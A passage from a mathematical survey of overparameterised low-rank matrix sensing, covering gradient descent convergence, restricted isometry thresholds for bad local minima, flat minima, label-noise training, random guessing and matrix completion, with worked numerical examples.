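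uᵀ(𝒜ᵀ𝒜(Q) − Q)u = ⟨G, Q⟩, with G = (1/n) Σᵢ ⟨Aᵢ, uuᵀ⟩ Aᵢ.

Away from u, G behaves like a random symmetric matrix whose largest singular values are of order √(d/n). A Q aligned with the top r singular directions of G sums r of these values. If Q were fixed before the data were drawn, its deviation would be only of order √(rd/n).

When d = 1,000, r = 10 and n = 200,000, a fixed Q with ten eigenvalues of size 1 has a deviation of about 0.32, but the worst such Q has a deviation of nearly 1, almost as large as Q itself.

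### Reaching order dr

After the first step of gradient descent, Q depends on the data, but it is not chosen to match G. Stöger and Zhu showed that this dependence is weak. For each unit vector w, they compared the real run with a hypothetical run that does not depend on the numbers ⟨Aᵢ, wwᵀ⟩, and proved that the two stay close. In the hypothetical run, the deviation along w is an average of n terms, and its typical size is ‖Q‖_F/√n. A net covering all directions w has a number of points exponential in d, so the largest deviation is of order √(d/n)‖Q‖_F. This is at most √(2rd/n) times the spectral norm of Q, so order dr measurements keep it small.

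The condition number enters through the starting point. Scale M* so that its largest eigenvalue is 1 and its smallest non-zero eigenvalue is 1/κ. The error of spectral initialisation is then of order √(dr/n). The proof needs this to be well below 1/κ, so the theorem requires

n ≥ C κ²dr.

Gradient descent then converges to M* at an exponential rate. The proof assumes R = r and uses the RIP, the spectral initialisation and the rotational symmetry of Gaussian measurements. Nuclear-norm minimisation still has a better guarantee by a factor of κ². Stöger and Zhu note that an earlier method reached order dr by taking its first few steps on the full d × d matrix. Those early steps are the hard part of the analysis when only the factor is trained.

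For R > r and a small random start, Stöger and Soltanolkotabi's theorem needs order κ⁴dr² measurements. *Understanding the Implicit Regularization of Gradient Descent in Over-parameterized Models* (2025) analyses a variant of gradient descent that needs the RIP of order 6r with δ of about 1/(r²κ⁵), or roughly κ¹⁰dr⁵ Gaussian measurements. Both sample sizes are independent of R but grow faster than linearly in r. These theorems leave open whether order dr measurements are enough for an overparameterised model.

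### Asymmetric matrices

A general d₁ × d₂ matrix needs two factors, M = VWᵀ, with R columns each. If D = 𝒜ᵀ𝒜(VWᵀ − M*), gradient descent updates them by

V ← V − ηDW, W ← W − ηDᵀV.

Soltanolkotabi and colleagues proved that a small random start still leads to M* for any R ≥ r. They assume the RIP of order 2r + 1 with δ ≤ c/(κ³√r), which takes on the order of κ⁶r²(d₁ + d₂) Gaussian measurements. If the largest singular value of M* is 1, the final error in spectral norm is at most of order α^(3/5), so making the start ten times smaller reduces the bound by a factor of about four.

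The new difficulty is that the factors are not unique. Doubling V and halving W leaves the product unchanged, but V then trains more slowly and W faster. Gradient descent largely avoids this problem without a penalty. In one step, the imbalance VᵀV − WᵀW changes by

η²(WᵀDᵀDW − VᵀDDᵀV).

The terms proportional to η cancel, so with infinitesimal steps the imbalance never changes. If the target is a 1 × 1 matrix equal to 1, and v starts at 0.001 and w at 0.0005, then v² − w² stays at 7.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the two factors differ by about 4 × 10⁻⁷ when vw reaches 1.

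In experiments by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues with finite steps and incomplete data, the imbalance grew at first and then levelled off at a small value, though still orders of magnitude larger than with complete data. Their proof therefore also tracks the imbalance in particular directions, and it requires a step size of order 1/(κ⁵ log(1/α)), ignoring its dependence on the dimensions.

### What extra columns cost in time

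These theorems bring the error down to a floor set by α. Getting below the floor can take very long when R > r. Recall the population step for a direction in which M* has eigenvalue μ, u ← u + η(μ − u²)u. Near the solution, a signal direction's error μ − u² shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ημ per step. A redundant direction has μ = 0 and follows

u ← u − ηu³.

Each step then adds about 2η to 1/u², so after t steps u² ≈ 1/(1/α² + 2ηt). With η = 0.01 and α = 10⁻³, reducing u² from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ takes 450 million steps, and reducing it by another factor of ten takes 4.5 billion. A signal direction with μ = 1 needs about 115 steps for each factor of ten.

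Xiong, Ding and Du (2023), in *How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing*, proved that for R > r and a small random start, the error ‖UUᵀ − M*‖_F is eventually at least of order α²/t, keeping only the dependence on α and t. Their proof is for complete data, so more measurements would not remove the slowdown. Earlier results combine to give a matching upper bound of order 1/t under the RIP. When R = r, there are no redundant directions and convergence is exponential. The slowdown matters little if an error of order α² is good enough, but it rules out fast convergence to the exact answer.

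Using two factors can help even when M* is symmetric. In a redundant direction, the updates become v ← v − ηvw² and w ← w − ηv²w. If v² exceeds w² by Δ, each step multiplies w by at most about 1 − ηΔ, and the product vw decays exponentially. A random start makes Δ of order α², and Xiong and colleagues proved a squared error of order exp(−cα²t). In the numerical example, each tenfold reduction in error would take about 230 million steps, but this number no longer grows as the error shrinks. Convergence is faster with a larger α. Xiong and colleagues also proposed rescaling the factors once, near the solution, to increase the imbalance, which makes the rate independent of α.

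Near-balance keeps the two factors growing together early on, and the remaining imbalance later removes the redundant directions. Xiong and colleagues assume the RIP of order 2R + 1 with δ of order 1/√(Rr), up to logarithms. For Gaussian measurements, this requires n of order dR²r. With d = 100 and r = 2, dR²r exceeds the matrix's 10,000 entries once R reaches 8, even without constant factors.

### Preconditioning

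Preconditioning changes the step instead of the model. Zhang, Fattahi and Zhang (2021), in *Preconditioned Gradient Descent for Over-Parameterized Nonconvex Matrix Factorization*, trace the slowdown to the loss of local restricted convexity when R > r. Their method multiplies the gradient by (UᵀU + λI)⁻¹, which only requires inverting an R × R matrix. A redundant direction then follows

u ← u(1 − ηu²/(u² + λ)).

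If λ is small compared with u², the direction shrinks by a factor of about 1 − η per step, however small it already is. If λ is much larger than u², convergence slows again. The method therefore ties λ to the current error. A related method keeps λ fixed and converges quickly only down to a chosen accuracy. Preconditioning also removes most of the dependence on κ near the solution, because it enlarges the steps in weak signal directions.

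Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing from Noisy Measurements via Alternating Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, update V and W in turn, which removes the need for λ. They prove exponential convergence from any random start, assuming the RIP of order R + r with any δ below 1, so n of order d(R + r) is enough.

The stated rate applies from the first step, which seems too optimistic. If M*W = 0 and VᵀM* = 0, each update only multiplies V and W by 1 − η, even with complete data, and training never finds M*. A random start is almost never exactly orthogonal to the signal, but in high dimensions it is often nearly orthogonal, so a slow first stage is likely.

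### Weight normalisation and balancing penalties

Wei and colleagues separate directions from magnitudes by writing M = BΘBᵀ, where B has R orthonormal columns and Θ is a symmetric R × R matrix. For a fixed B the loss is quadratic in Θ, so a redundant magnitude shrinks by a constant factor per step. After an initial phase, the bound on the error falls by a factor of

1 − c(R − r)⁴/(κ⁴d²R²r)

per step, so extra columns speed up training instead of slowing it down. The price is the extremely small δ described earlier, for which the Gaussian sample size exceeds the number of unknowns.

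Most of the experiments also had plenty of data. One used 50,000 measurements of a symmetric 300 × 300 matrix, which has 45,150 independent entries. The exception was an image encoded as a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix of rank 1, which had 524,800 independent entries but also only 50,000 measurements. There, 100 steps with weight normalisation gave a more accurate image than 200 steps of gradient descent. A follow-up by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Direction–Magnitude Decomposition for Low-Rank Matrix Optimization*, reduces the growth in the number of steps from κ⁴ to κ², but its proof covers only fully observed matrices.

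Adding a balancing penalty, ‖VᵀV − WᵀW‖_F²/8, does not restore an exponential rate. Chen, Zhang and Zhang, in *Convergence Rates of Factorized Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Asymmetric Matrix Sensing* (October 2026), proved an upper bound of order 1/t for R > r and gave an example that attains it. With this penalty, the population loss for the stacked matrix Z, with V above W, has the same form as in the symmetric problem, so redundant directions shrink at a rate proportional to the cube of their size. The penalty also removes the imbalance that would have made them shrink faster. When R = r the rate is exponential, but the penalty may not be necessary even then. Cui and Xu, in *Convexity in Disguise* (2026), proved exponential convergence without it when the rank is known and the starting point is near the target, including with noise.

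The table compares the results for R > r.

| Method | Condition on the measurements | Start | Error after t steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on UUᵀ | Complete data | Small, random | At least of order 1/t |
| Gradient descent on VWᵀ (Xiong and colleagues) | Order 2R + 1, δ about 1/√(Rr) | Small, random | Exponential, slower for small α |
| The same with one rescaling | Same | Small, random | Exponential, independent of α |
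| Alternating preconditioning (Liu and colleagues) | Order R + r, δ < 1 | Any random | Exponential, independent of κ |
| Weight normalisation (Wei and colleagues) | Order R + r + 1, δ about (R − r)⁶/(κ²d³R⁴r) | Random | Exponential, faster for large R |
| Balancing penalty (Chen and colleagues) | n of order κ²(d₁ + d₂)R² or more | Near M* | Order 1/t |

Every upper bound in the table has a condition that depends on R. The theorems that guarantee recovery only down to an error floor set by α need the RIP only up to an order proportional to r. In the current theory, fast convergence to the exact answer therefore requires more measurements as the model grows.

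### Noisy labels

With noise of variance σ² on the labels, an overparameterised model eventually fits the noise. The noise ξᵢ adds the matrix

E = (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢAᵢ

to the signal that drives training, and the spectral norm of E is of order σ√(d/n). Like the deviation 𝒜ᵀ𝒜(Q) − Q, this matrix makes the error directions grow. If its spectral norm is small compared with the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of M*, training fits the signal well before the noise.

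Ding and colleagues proved that gradient descent from a small random start then passes through a matrix with

‖UUᵀ − M*‖_F² ≤ C κ²σ²rd/n,

for any R ≥ r. They use the RIP of order 2r with the δ of order 1/(κ²√r) given earlier. No method can improve on σ²rd/n by more than a constant factor in the worst case, so the bound is optimal apart from κ². For R = r and a spectral start, Stöger and Zhu obtained the same error with only order κ²dr Gaussian measurements. Their bound holds for exponentially many steps in d, so early stopping is not a concern there.

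For larger R, the user has to choose when to stop without knowing M*. Ding and colleagues set aside some measurements and keep the iterate with the lowest loss on them. The held-out measurements are independent of the iterates, so this step does not require the RIP. The concentration inequality for one fixed matrix, applied to each of T iterates, is enough. With n_val held-out measurements, where n_val is of order log T/ε², every validation loss is within a fraction ε of its expected value, the squared error plus σ². The selected iterate therefore satisfies

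selected error ≤ ((1 + ε) × best error + 2εσ²)/(1 − ε),

where both errors are squared.

ε must be about κ²rd/n for the last term to stay at the level of the theorem's bound. If the training set has the size κ⁴dr² that the RIP condition requires, ε is about 1/(κ²r) and n_val is of order κ⁴r² log T. The validation set is then smaller than the training set by a factor of about d/log T.

The simulations used a 50 × 50 factor, 900 training measurements and 100 held-out ones, with true ranks from 1 to 20. The error rose roughly in proportion to r and σ², and the iterates chosen by validation had close to the lowest error. The same method worked for a deep network trained to reproduce a single noisy image, a case the theorem does not cover. Using 10% of the pixels as held-out data to decide when to stop gave a signal-to-noise ratio of 30.15 decibels, compared with 30.20 at the best stopping time.

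The preconditioned method of Liu and colleagues does not need early stopping. Its squared error settles at order σ²Rd log d/n, which has no factor κ² but grows with the search rank R, because each extra column lets the model fit more noise. Ignoring constants, for d = 100, r = 2 and κ = 3, this is smaller than Ding and colleagues' bound only for R up to 3. The method suits problems where the rank is roughly known but the target is badly conditioned.

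### The sensitivity of individual solutions

Bounds that cover all local minima do not distinguish between two solutions with the same R. Shi and Ma's *Over-parameterization Is Neither Robust nor Fragile in Matrix Sensing* (October 2026) bounds how far label noise moves a particular solution. It pairs M_τ, a solution for labels whose noise has root-mean-square size τ, with M₀, a nearby solution for clean labels, and defines the sensitivity as ‖M_τ − M₀‖_F/τ.

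Suppose M_τ has full rank R. Let b measure how strongly the training loss would fall if M_τ gained a component in the best new direction, and set b = 0 if no new direction lowers the loss. Let λ be the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of M_τ. If the RIP of order 2R holds with constant δ, M_τ satisfies certain stability conditions and b/λ < 1 − δ, then

‖M_τ − M₀‖_F ≤ 2τ√(1 + δ)/(1 − δ − b/λ).

For δ = 0.2, the sensitivity is at most 2.7 when b = 0 and 5.5 when b/λ = 0.4. A larger R tends to worsen the bound, because δ grows with the order and the smallest eigenvalue may shrink. But solutions with the same R can have very different values of b/λ.

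M₀ may differ from the true matrix M*, and must differ when R > r, because M₀ has rank R and M* has rank r. A separate bound compares the solution with M* directly. If a second-order stationary point has rank below R, it is a global minimiser and lies within τ/√(1 − δ) of M*, or 1.12τ for δ = 0.2.

Shi and Ma's algorithm adds two terms to the early gradient steps. One keeps the smallest eigenvalue from collapsing, and the other uses random probes to find directions that contribute to b, then reduces their effect. Both terms fade out, and training finishes on the original loss.

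They report that this reduces sensitivity by 18–29% for isotropic measurements and by 87–89% for "weak-tail" measurements, which record directions outside the target's column space at only 0.35 of their strength. The 87–89% range matches tests in which the clean and noisy runs shared a starting point. In the primary test, where each run started from its own data, the median reduction was 82% for weak-tail measurements and about 21% for both isotropic kinds. Sensitivity and reconstruction error both improved in 73 of 75 cases.

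The tests used n = 6dR measurements, with d between 50 and 150 and R between 5 and 12. At d = 50, n is at least 1,500, more than the 1,275 independent entries of the matrix, so not all of the tests involved scarce data. An existing method that minimises absolute instead of squared residuals came close to the new algorithm. With shared starting points and all measurement types pooled, its median sensitivity was 0.776 times that of the plain method, compared with 0.751 for the new algorithm.

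## Local minima, flat minima and random guessing

Most of the gradient descent theorems so far follow training step by step from a small initialisation. Other work studies the points where training could end. A local minimum is a setting of U from which no small change lowers the training loss. It is bad if UUᵀ differs from the true matrix M*. If the design leaves no bad local minima, any method that reliably reaches a local minimum recovers M*, wherever it starts.

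### How the RIP excludes bad local minima

*Global Optimality of Local Search for Low Rank Matrix Recovery* (Bhojanapalli, Neyshabur and Srebro, 2016) proved that noiseless matrix sensing has no bad local minima if the measurements have the RIP of order 2R with δ < 1/5. The proof combines two facts about a local minimum U. Let Q = UUᵀ − M* be the error and P the projection onto the column space of U.

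The gradient vanishes at a local minimum, so 𝒜ᵀ𝒜(Q)U = 0. It follows that 𝒜(Q) is perpendicular to 𝒜(ZUᵀ) for every d × R matrix Z. The matrix QP has the form ZUᵀ, so the inner-product lemma gives

‖QP‖_F² = ⟨Q, QP⟩ ≤ δ‖Q‖_F ‖QP‖_F,

and hence ‖QP‖_F ≤ δ‖Q‖_F. Any error therefore lies mostly outside the column space of U, in directions of M* that the model has missed.

The loss also cannot curve downwards in any direction. Write M* = U*U*ᵀ, where U* has R columns, and choose the rotation of U* that best matches U. Let uⱼ be the columns of U and Δⱼ the columns of U − U*. Moving each uⱼ towards its counterpart must not lower the loss. Adding up these R conditions gives 2Σⱼ‖𝒜(uⱼΔⱼᵀ)‖² ≥ ‖𝒜(Q)‖², which the RIP turns into

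Σⱼ ‖uⱼΔⱼᵀ‖_F² ≥ (1 − δ)/(2(1 + δ)) · ‖Q‖_F².

A separate lemma shows that the same sum is at most ‖Q‖_F²/8 + 17‖QP‖_F²/4. Since ‖QP‖_F ≤ δ‖Q‖_F, a non-zero Q would require

(1 − δ)/(2(1 + δ)) − 1/8 ≤ 17δ²/4.

At δ = 1/5 the left side is 0.208 and the right side is 0.170, and the gap widens as δ shrinks, so Q must be zero.

In simulations with R = r and d = 100, gradient descent on Gaussian measurements began to succeed at about n = 2dr. Random and spectral initialisation did equally well, as one would expect if there are no bad local minima.

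Training could still stall near saddle points. Bhojanapalli and colleagues showed that, when δ < 1/10, every saddle point has a direction in which the loss curves downwards at a rate of at least 4/5 of the R-th singular value of M*. Gradient descent with small random perturbations therefore finds M* in polynomial time when R = r. When R > r, that singular value is zero, so this result no longer guarantees polynomial time, although there are still no bad minima.

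Josz and Ouyang (2026), in *Computing Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz exponents via composition and symmetry*, explained why convergence is slow near the solution when R > r by comparing the gradient with the loss. In a redundant direction of size u, the loss is of order u⁴ and its gradient is of order u³, so the gradient shrinks like the loss to the power 3/4. Exponential convergence needs a power of 1/2. Under the RIP, the power is 3/4 at every perfect fit of UUᵀ with R > r, but 1/2 at almost every perfect fit of VWᵀ. This agrees with the faster convergence of two slightly unbalanced factors.

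### The sharp threshold

Zhang (2021), in *Sharp Global Guarantees for Nonconvex Low-Rank Matrix Recovery in the Overparameterized Regime*, found how large δ may be. If the constant of order R + r satisfies

δ < 1/(1 + √(r/R)),

there are no bad local minima. For R = r the threshold is 1/2, and for R = 4r it is 2/3.

For a given U and M*, the proof minimises δ over all designs that make U a bad local minimum. This problem is convex because the design is free to vary, even though checking the RIP of a given design is NP-hard. A lower bound on the smallest δ over all pairs U and M* gives a threshold below which no design has a bad local minimum.

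A small example shows why extra columns help. Let eⱼ be the j-th coordinate vector and M* = e₁e₁ᵀ. Suppose the design shrinks the squared length of e₁e₁ᵀ − e₂e₂ᵀ to 2/7 of its value and preserves everything perpendicular to it. After the best rescaling, the RIP constant is 5/9 ≈ 0.56 at every order 2 and above.

With R = 1, UUᵀ = (5/9)e₂e₂ᵀ is a bad local minimum. The design gives e₂e₂ᵀ and e₁e₁ᵀ similar measurements, so a column along e₂ partly fits the data from e₁e₁ᵀ, and turning it towards e₁ raises the loss at first. With R = 2, the spare column can grow along e₁ while the other stays fixed, which lowers the loss immediately. The design's restricted isometry constant is also below 0.586, the threshold for R = 2 and r = 1, so there are no other bad local minima.

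Zhang tested a 4 × 4 example with δ = 1/2. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random part of the data at each step, ended at a bad minimum in 11 of 100 runs with R = 1 and in none with R = 2. Most runs with R = 1 succeeded even though a bad minimum existed. Earlier, *Sharp Restricted Isometry Bounds for the Inexistence of Spurious Local Minima* (2019) noted that local search often succeeds every time even where theory cannot exclude bad minima.

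*Sharp recovery and landscape guarantees for the nonconvex matrix LASSO* (McRae and Zhang, 2026) extends the same threshold to two factors VWᵀ without a balancing penalty, and shows that the threshold is sharp for every R ≥ r.

Although the threshold is higher, the order of the RIP also grows with R. The last column of the table gives the estimated number of Gaussian measurements needed, relative to R = r, using the rule that n is proportional to (R + r)d/δ².

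| Search rank R | Order of the RIP | Threshold for δ | Relative sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 2r | 0.500 | 1 |
| 4r | 5r | 0.667 | 1.4 |
| 9r | 10r | 0.750 | 2.2 |
| 100r | 101r | 0.909 | 15 |

By this rule, Gaussian designs gain nothing from the higher threshold.

More basically, the theorem applies only where bad interpolators do not exist, because an RIP constant of order R + r below 1 means that M* is the only matrix of rank at most R that fits the data perfectly. The RIP of order R + r over all d × d matrices needs at least d(R + r) measurements, and U has only dR entries, so the model has fewer parameters than measurements even when R exceeds r.

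For any design, when R ≥ d, every local minimum of the training loss is a global minimum. This guarantees a perfect fit but not a low test error.

### When extra columns create bad minima

McRae and Zhang also found designs for which raising R creates a bad minimum. Their construction can be illustrated with M* = e₁e₁ᵀ and d = 20. Let the design shrink the squared length of

G = e₁e₁ᵀ − (e₂e₂ᵀ + … + e₁₀e₁₀ᵀ)/3

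to one eighth and preserve everything perpendicular to G. Low-rank matrices overlap only partly with G, so the rescaled RIP constant is 0.32 at order 2 but 0.78 from order 10 upwards.

The theorem excludes bad minima for every R from 1 to 8. At R = 9 the threshold is 0.75, and there is a bad minimum that replaces e₁e₁ᵀ with nine components of size 0.26. For R ≥ 13 the threshold exceeds 0.78 and the guarantee holds again.

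Gaussian data showed a similar pattern. For a 50 × 51 matrix of rank 2 and 475 measurements, training from random starts succeeded at R = 2, sometimes failed at slightly larger R, and succeeded again as R grew further. Recovery was possible at large R, even though many matrices fit the measurements perfectly, because the loss included a tiny nuclear-norm penalty that gave it a unique global minimum.

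McRae and Zhang point out that training from a small initialisation may avoid bad minima that exist elsewhere, because its guarantees require the RIP only at an order set by r, though with a much smaller δ.

### Noise and penalties on the factors

For labels with Gaussian noise of variance σ², Bhojanapalli and colleagues stated that every local minimum satisfies ‖UUᵀ − M*‖_F ≤ 20σ√(log d/n) if the restricted isometry constant of order 2R is below 1/10. This bound cannot hold in general, because for large d its square is smaller than the minimax error, which is of order σ²rd/n. The proof appears to apply a noise bound for a fixed matrix to a matrix that depends on the noise.

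McRae and Zhang's bound avoids this conflict. Let ν be the spectral norm of the noise matrix (1/n)Σᵢ ξᵢAᵢ, which is of order σ√(d/n) for Gaussian measurements. Add the penalty λ(‖V‖_F² + ‖W‖_F²)/2 to half the training loss, and let δ_c be the sharp threshold 1/(1 + √(r/R)). Then every local minimum satisfies

‖VWᵀ − M*‖_F ≤ (6√r λ + √(R + r) · max(ν − λ, 0)) / (δ_c − δ).

Without a penalty, the squared error is of order σ²Rd/n, so it grows with the search rank R. With λ = ν, it is of order σ²rd/n, the minimax rate, for every R that meets the RIP condition.

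The penalty works because the smallest value of (‖V‖_F² + ‖W‖_F²)/2 over all factorisations of M is the nuclear norm of M. Penalising the size of the factors (weight decay) therefore penalises the nuclear norm.

Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Restricted Isometry Thresholds for Global Minima of Rank-Restricted Matrix LASSO*, proved that error bounds for global minima of the penalised loss require the RIP only at an order set by r. For example, if the RIP constant of order 2r is below 0.707 and λ is at least a constant times ν, the error is of order √r λ for every R ≥ r. This covers fully overparameterised models, but the theorem does not give a method for finding a global minimum.

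### Flat minima

Besides adding a penalty, one can favour some perfect fits over others by choosing flat minima, near which the training loss rises slowly as the parameters change. One measure of flatness is the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter. Take a model with two parameters v and w, prediction vw and loss (vw − 1)². At a perfect fit the trace is 2(v² + w²). The settings v = w = 1 and v = 2, w = 0.5 both predict 1, but the first is flatter, with a trace of 4 rather than 8.5.

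For matrix sensing with M = VWᵀ, changing one entry of V or W changes M by a multiple of a rank-one matrix. At a perfect fit, the second derivative with respect to that entry is 2‖𝒜(B)‖², where B is the rank-one change in M per unit change in the entry. Under the RIP of order 1, ‖𝒜(B)‖² is within a factor of 1 ± δ of ‖B‖_F². Adding up over all entries gives a trace of about

2d(‖V‖_F² + ‖W‖_F²).

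Its smallest value over all factorisations of M is 4d times the nuclear norm, up to the same factor of 1 ± δ. The flattest perfect fit therefore has a nuclear norm at most (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) times the smallest possible, or 1.22 times for δ = 0.1.

Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues (2023), in *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization*, proved this for products of D matrices, for any D ≥ 2. The smallest trace for a given M is proportional to the nuclear norm of M raised to the power 2 − 2/D, up to a factor of 1 ± δ. Minimising this power also minimises the norm, so depth does not change the preference. If all the layers must be diagonal, however, flatness favours a small sum of |wᵢ|^(2−2/D), and the preference for sparsity weakens as D grows.

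Under the RIP of order 2, Gatmiry and colleagues showed that the flattest fit satisfies

‖M − M*‖_F² ≤ 8δ/(1 − δ)² · (nuclear norm of M*)².

If M* has r equal singular values, its squared nuclear norm is r‖M*‖_F². With r = 2 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 16% of ‖M*‖_F². For Gaussian measurements they proved a better bound, which gives a small relative error when n is of order dr, up to logarithmic factors.

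At depth 2, Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery*, had already proved exact recovery. They showed that the flattest fits minimise the nuclear norm of C₁MC₂, where

C₁ = ((1/(nd)) Σᵢ AᵢAᵢᵀ)^(1/2)

and C₂ is the same with AᵢᵀAᵢ. For Gaussian measurements with d = 100 and n = 2,000, the eigenvalues of both matrices are within about 2% of 1, so this is almost ordinary nuclear-norm minimisation. With n of order dr, and d at least a constant times log n, every flattest fit equals M* exactly, however large R is. In matrix completion, which lacks the RIP, they proved only approximate recovery, although their experiments suggested that it is exact there too.

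These theorems concern the flattest of all perfect fits and do not describe how an algorithm would reach it.

### Training with label noise

One way to move towards flatter fits is to add fresh random noise to the labels at every training step. In the two-number model, a step of gradient descent with noise ε on the label is

v ← v − gw, w ← w − gv, with g = 2η(vw − 1 − ε).

Squaring and subtracting shows that each step multiplies v² − w² by exactly 1 − g². Without noise, training stops at a perfect fit because g is zero there. With noise, g² still averages about 4η²σ² near a perfect fit, so the imbalance keeps shrinking while vw stays close to 1. Starting from v = 2 and w = 0.5, with η = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, the imbalance halves about every 6,900 steps. The parameters drift along the set of perfect fits towards |v| = |w| = 1, where the Hessian trace is smallest.

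Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, recount how theorists generalised this argument. In 2020 Blanc and colleagues proved that stochastic gradient descent with label noise leaves a perfect fit unless its Hessian trace is the smallest among nearby perfect fits. HaoChen and colleagues then proved global convergence for diagonal linear networks with a specially designed step-size schedule, and Damian and colleagues allowed a constant step size. Later work followed the drift over order 1/η² steps, which is also the time scale in the two-number model. Outside special cases such as diagonal linear networks, the theory shows that training moves towards flatter fits, but not that it finds the flattest one.

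Li and colleagues studied Adam, a widely used optimiser that divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its gradient's typical size. With label noise, Adam reduces the sum of the square roots of the second derivatives instead of their sum.

In the sparse model w = u⊙u − v⊙v with features of equal scale, the second derivatives are proportional to uᵢ² and vᵢ². Stochastic gradient descent therefore favours a small ℓ1 norm, whereas Adam favours a small Σ√|wᵢ|. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) have the same ℓ1 norm, but their sums of square roots are 1 and 1.41, so Adam favours the sparse vector (1, 0). In experiments, Adam recovered sparse vectors from less data than stochastic gradient descent. It had no advantage in deep matrix factorisation, probably because its measure of flatness does not favour low rank.

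### Guessing until the data fit

Guess and check repeatedly draws all the weights at random until the training loss falls below a chosen threshold, so it doesn't favour any solution over another. According to the volume hypothesis, it generalises well because most weight settings that fit the data also predict well. Alexander and colleagues report that experiments on neural networks have given conflicting results. Chiang and colleagues found that guessing matched gradient descent, while Peleg and Hein found it worse, especially for wide networks.

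Alexander and colleagues proved two theorems about guessing in matrix sensing. The model is a product of D weight matrices, with an optional nonlinear function between layers. Its width, the size of the inner layers, is large enough to allow every d × d matrix.

The first theorem covers linear models and odd nonlinearities such as tanh, with independent, symmetrically distributed weights scaled according to the width. For any fixed thresholds on training loss and test error, as the width grows, the probability of a low test error given a low training loss approaches what it would be without any training data. For Gaussian weights, the difference is at most of order 1/√width. In the limit, drawing random weights until they fit the training data is no more likely to give a low test error than a single random draw.

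This is because a very wide random network produces a matrix M with nearly independent Gaussian entries. The training loss depends only on the part of M in the span of the measurement matrices, and the test error only on the part perpendicular to it. These parts are independent for a Gaussian matrix, so fitting the data gives no information about the perpendicular part. The proof holds for any measurement matrices, so choosing ones with excellent RIP constants would not help.

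The second theorem, which concerns depth, assumes a linear model, a target of rank 1 and Frobenius norm 1, measurements with the RIP of order 2 for some δ < 1, and Gaussian weights rescaled so that their product has norm 1. Under these assumptions, a guess with training loss below ε has test error below cε, except with probability of order 1/D, where c is a constant that depends only on δ.

Here random weights already tend to produce nearly rank-one matrices, because multiplying many random matrices stretches some directions much more than others. For square Gaussian matrices of width 5, the ratio of the second singular value to the first shrinks by about 13% per layer in long products. The difference between a nearly rank-one guess and a rank-one target is close to a matrix of rank at most 2, so under the RIP of order 2, a small training loss implies a small test error. The proof also requires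 that the probability of fitting the data does not vanish as depth grows, because otherwise most of the guesses that fit might be the rare ones that are not close to rank 1. The argument requires the target M* to have rank 1, since the product approaches rank 1 with depth whatever the rank of M*.

Comparing random guessing with gradient descent separates the effects of the algorithm, the architecture and the design on generalisation. In a wide network of depth 2, gradient descent from a small initialisation recovers M* under the RIP, while random guessing with the same design and architecture does no better than chance, so the low rank comes from the algorithm. In a deep network with normalised random weights, the low rank comes from the architecture, and random guessing is enough. In both cases the design ensures that a low-rank matrix which fits the data is close to M*, but it does not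 make the fitted matrix low rank.

Alexander and colleagues tested both theorems on 5 × 5 targets of rank 1, with 15 measurements and eight trials per setting. At depth 2, the median test error of guessing rose with width until it matched that of a single random draw. At width 5, with normalised weights, the error of guessing fell as depth increased to 10, approaching gradient descent's. Gradient descent did well throughout with linear and tanh models, but less well at depth 2 with leaky ReLU, a nonlinearity the first theorem does not cover.

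The second theorem does not cover the depth experiment, even for linear models. The 5 × 5 matrices of rank at most 2 form a 16-dimensional set whose algebraic degree, 175, is odd, so any 15 measurements send some non-zero matrix of rank at most 2 to zero. The RIP constant of order 2 is therefore at least 1, and the benefit of depth in these tests did not depend on the RIP holding for every matrix of rank 2.

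## Measurements that lack restricted isometry

Matrix completion and phase retrieval are widely studied, but both lack the RIP at any useful sample size. In matrix completion, some rank-one matrices have measurements that are all zero, and in phase retrieval, some have measurements far larger than the RIP allows. Theorists have still proved recovery in both, using conditions weaker than the RIP or conditions that restrict the target instead of the measurements.

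### Matrix completion

Suppose a learner sees each entry of a d × d matrix M independently with probability p, so that n is about pd². Dividing the observed entries by √p makes their squared length equal ‖M‖_F² on average. But unless the learner sees every entry, a rank-one matrix whose only non-zero entry is unobserved measures as zero, which keeps δ₁ at 1 or above under any rescaling. For a 100 × 100 matrix, reading 9,999 of the 10,000 entries gives δ₁ = 1, whereas the earlier example, which recorded everything except the trace, had δ₄ ≤ 0.04.

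No method can overcome this obstacle. Cai and Zhang (2013), in *ROP*, give the example of a matrix with a single non-zero row. It has rank 1, but recovering it requires observing every entry of that row.

*Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (2008) excludes such matrices with a condition called incoherence. Let V have r orthonormal columns that span the column space of M*. The squared lengths of its d rows sum to r, so they average r/d. A positive semidefinite M* is μ-incoherent if no row of V has a squared length above μr/d. The smallest μ that satisfies this ranges from 1, for a matrix spread evenly over all coordinates, to d/r, for one confined to r coordinates.

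Recovering an incoherent matrix from a sample of its entries still takes slightly more data than Gaussian sensing. If the learner sees no entry in some row of a rank-one matrix, it cannot recover that row. When each entry of a d × d matrix is observed with probability p, the expected number of unseen rows is about d·exp(−pd). This falls below 1 only when the number of observed entries, n, exceeds d log d, which is about 6,900 for d = 1,000. *Harnessing Structures in Big Data via Guaranteed Low-Rank Matrix Estimation* (2018) extends this to rank r, with a lower bound of order dr log d for any algorithm.

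### Completion by gradient descent

Ma and Fattahi (2024), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent with Small Initialization for Unregularized Matrix Completion*, proved that gradient descent on M = UUᵀ recovers an incoherent M* for any search rank R ≥ r. Scale M* so that its largest eigenvalue is 1. Training starts at U = αZ, where Z has spectral norm 1 and overlaps with every signal direction. Any orthogonal matrix will do when R = d, and a rescaled Gaussian one when R is at least d/2. Suppose p is at least of order

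κ⁶μ⁴r⁹ log⁶(1/α) log²d / d.

Then, after about κ log(1/α)/η steps, the error ‖UUᵀ − M*‖_F is at most of order κr√(μ/p) · α.

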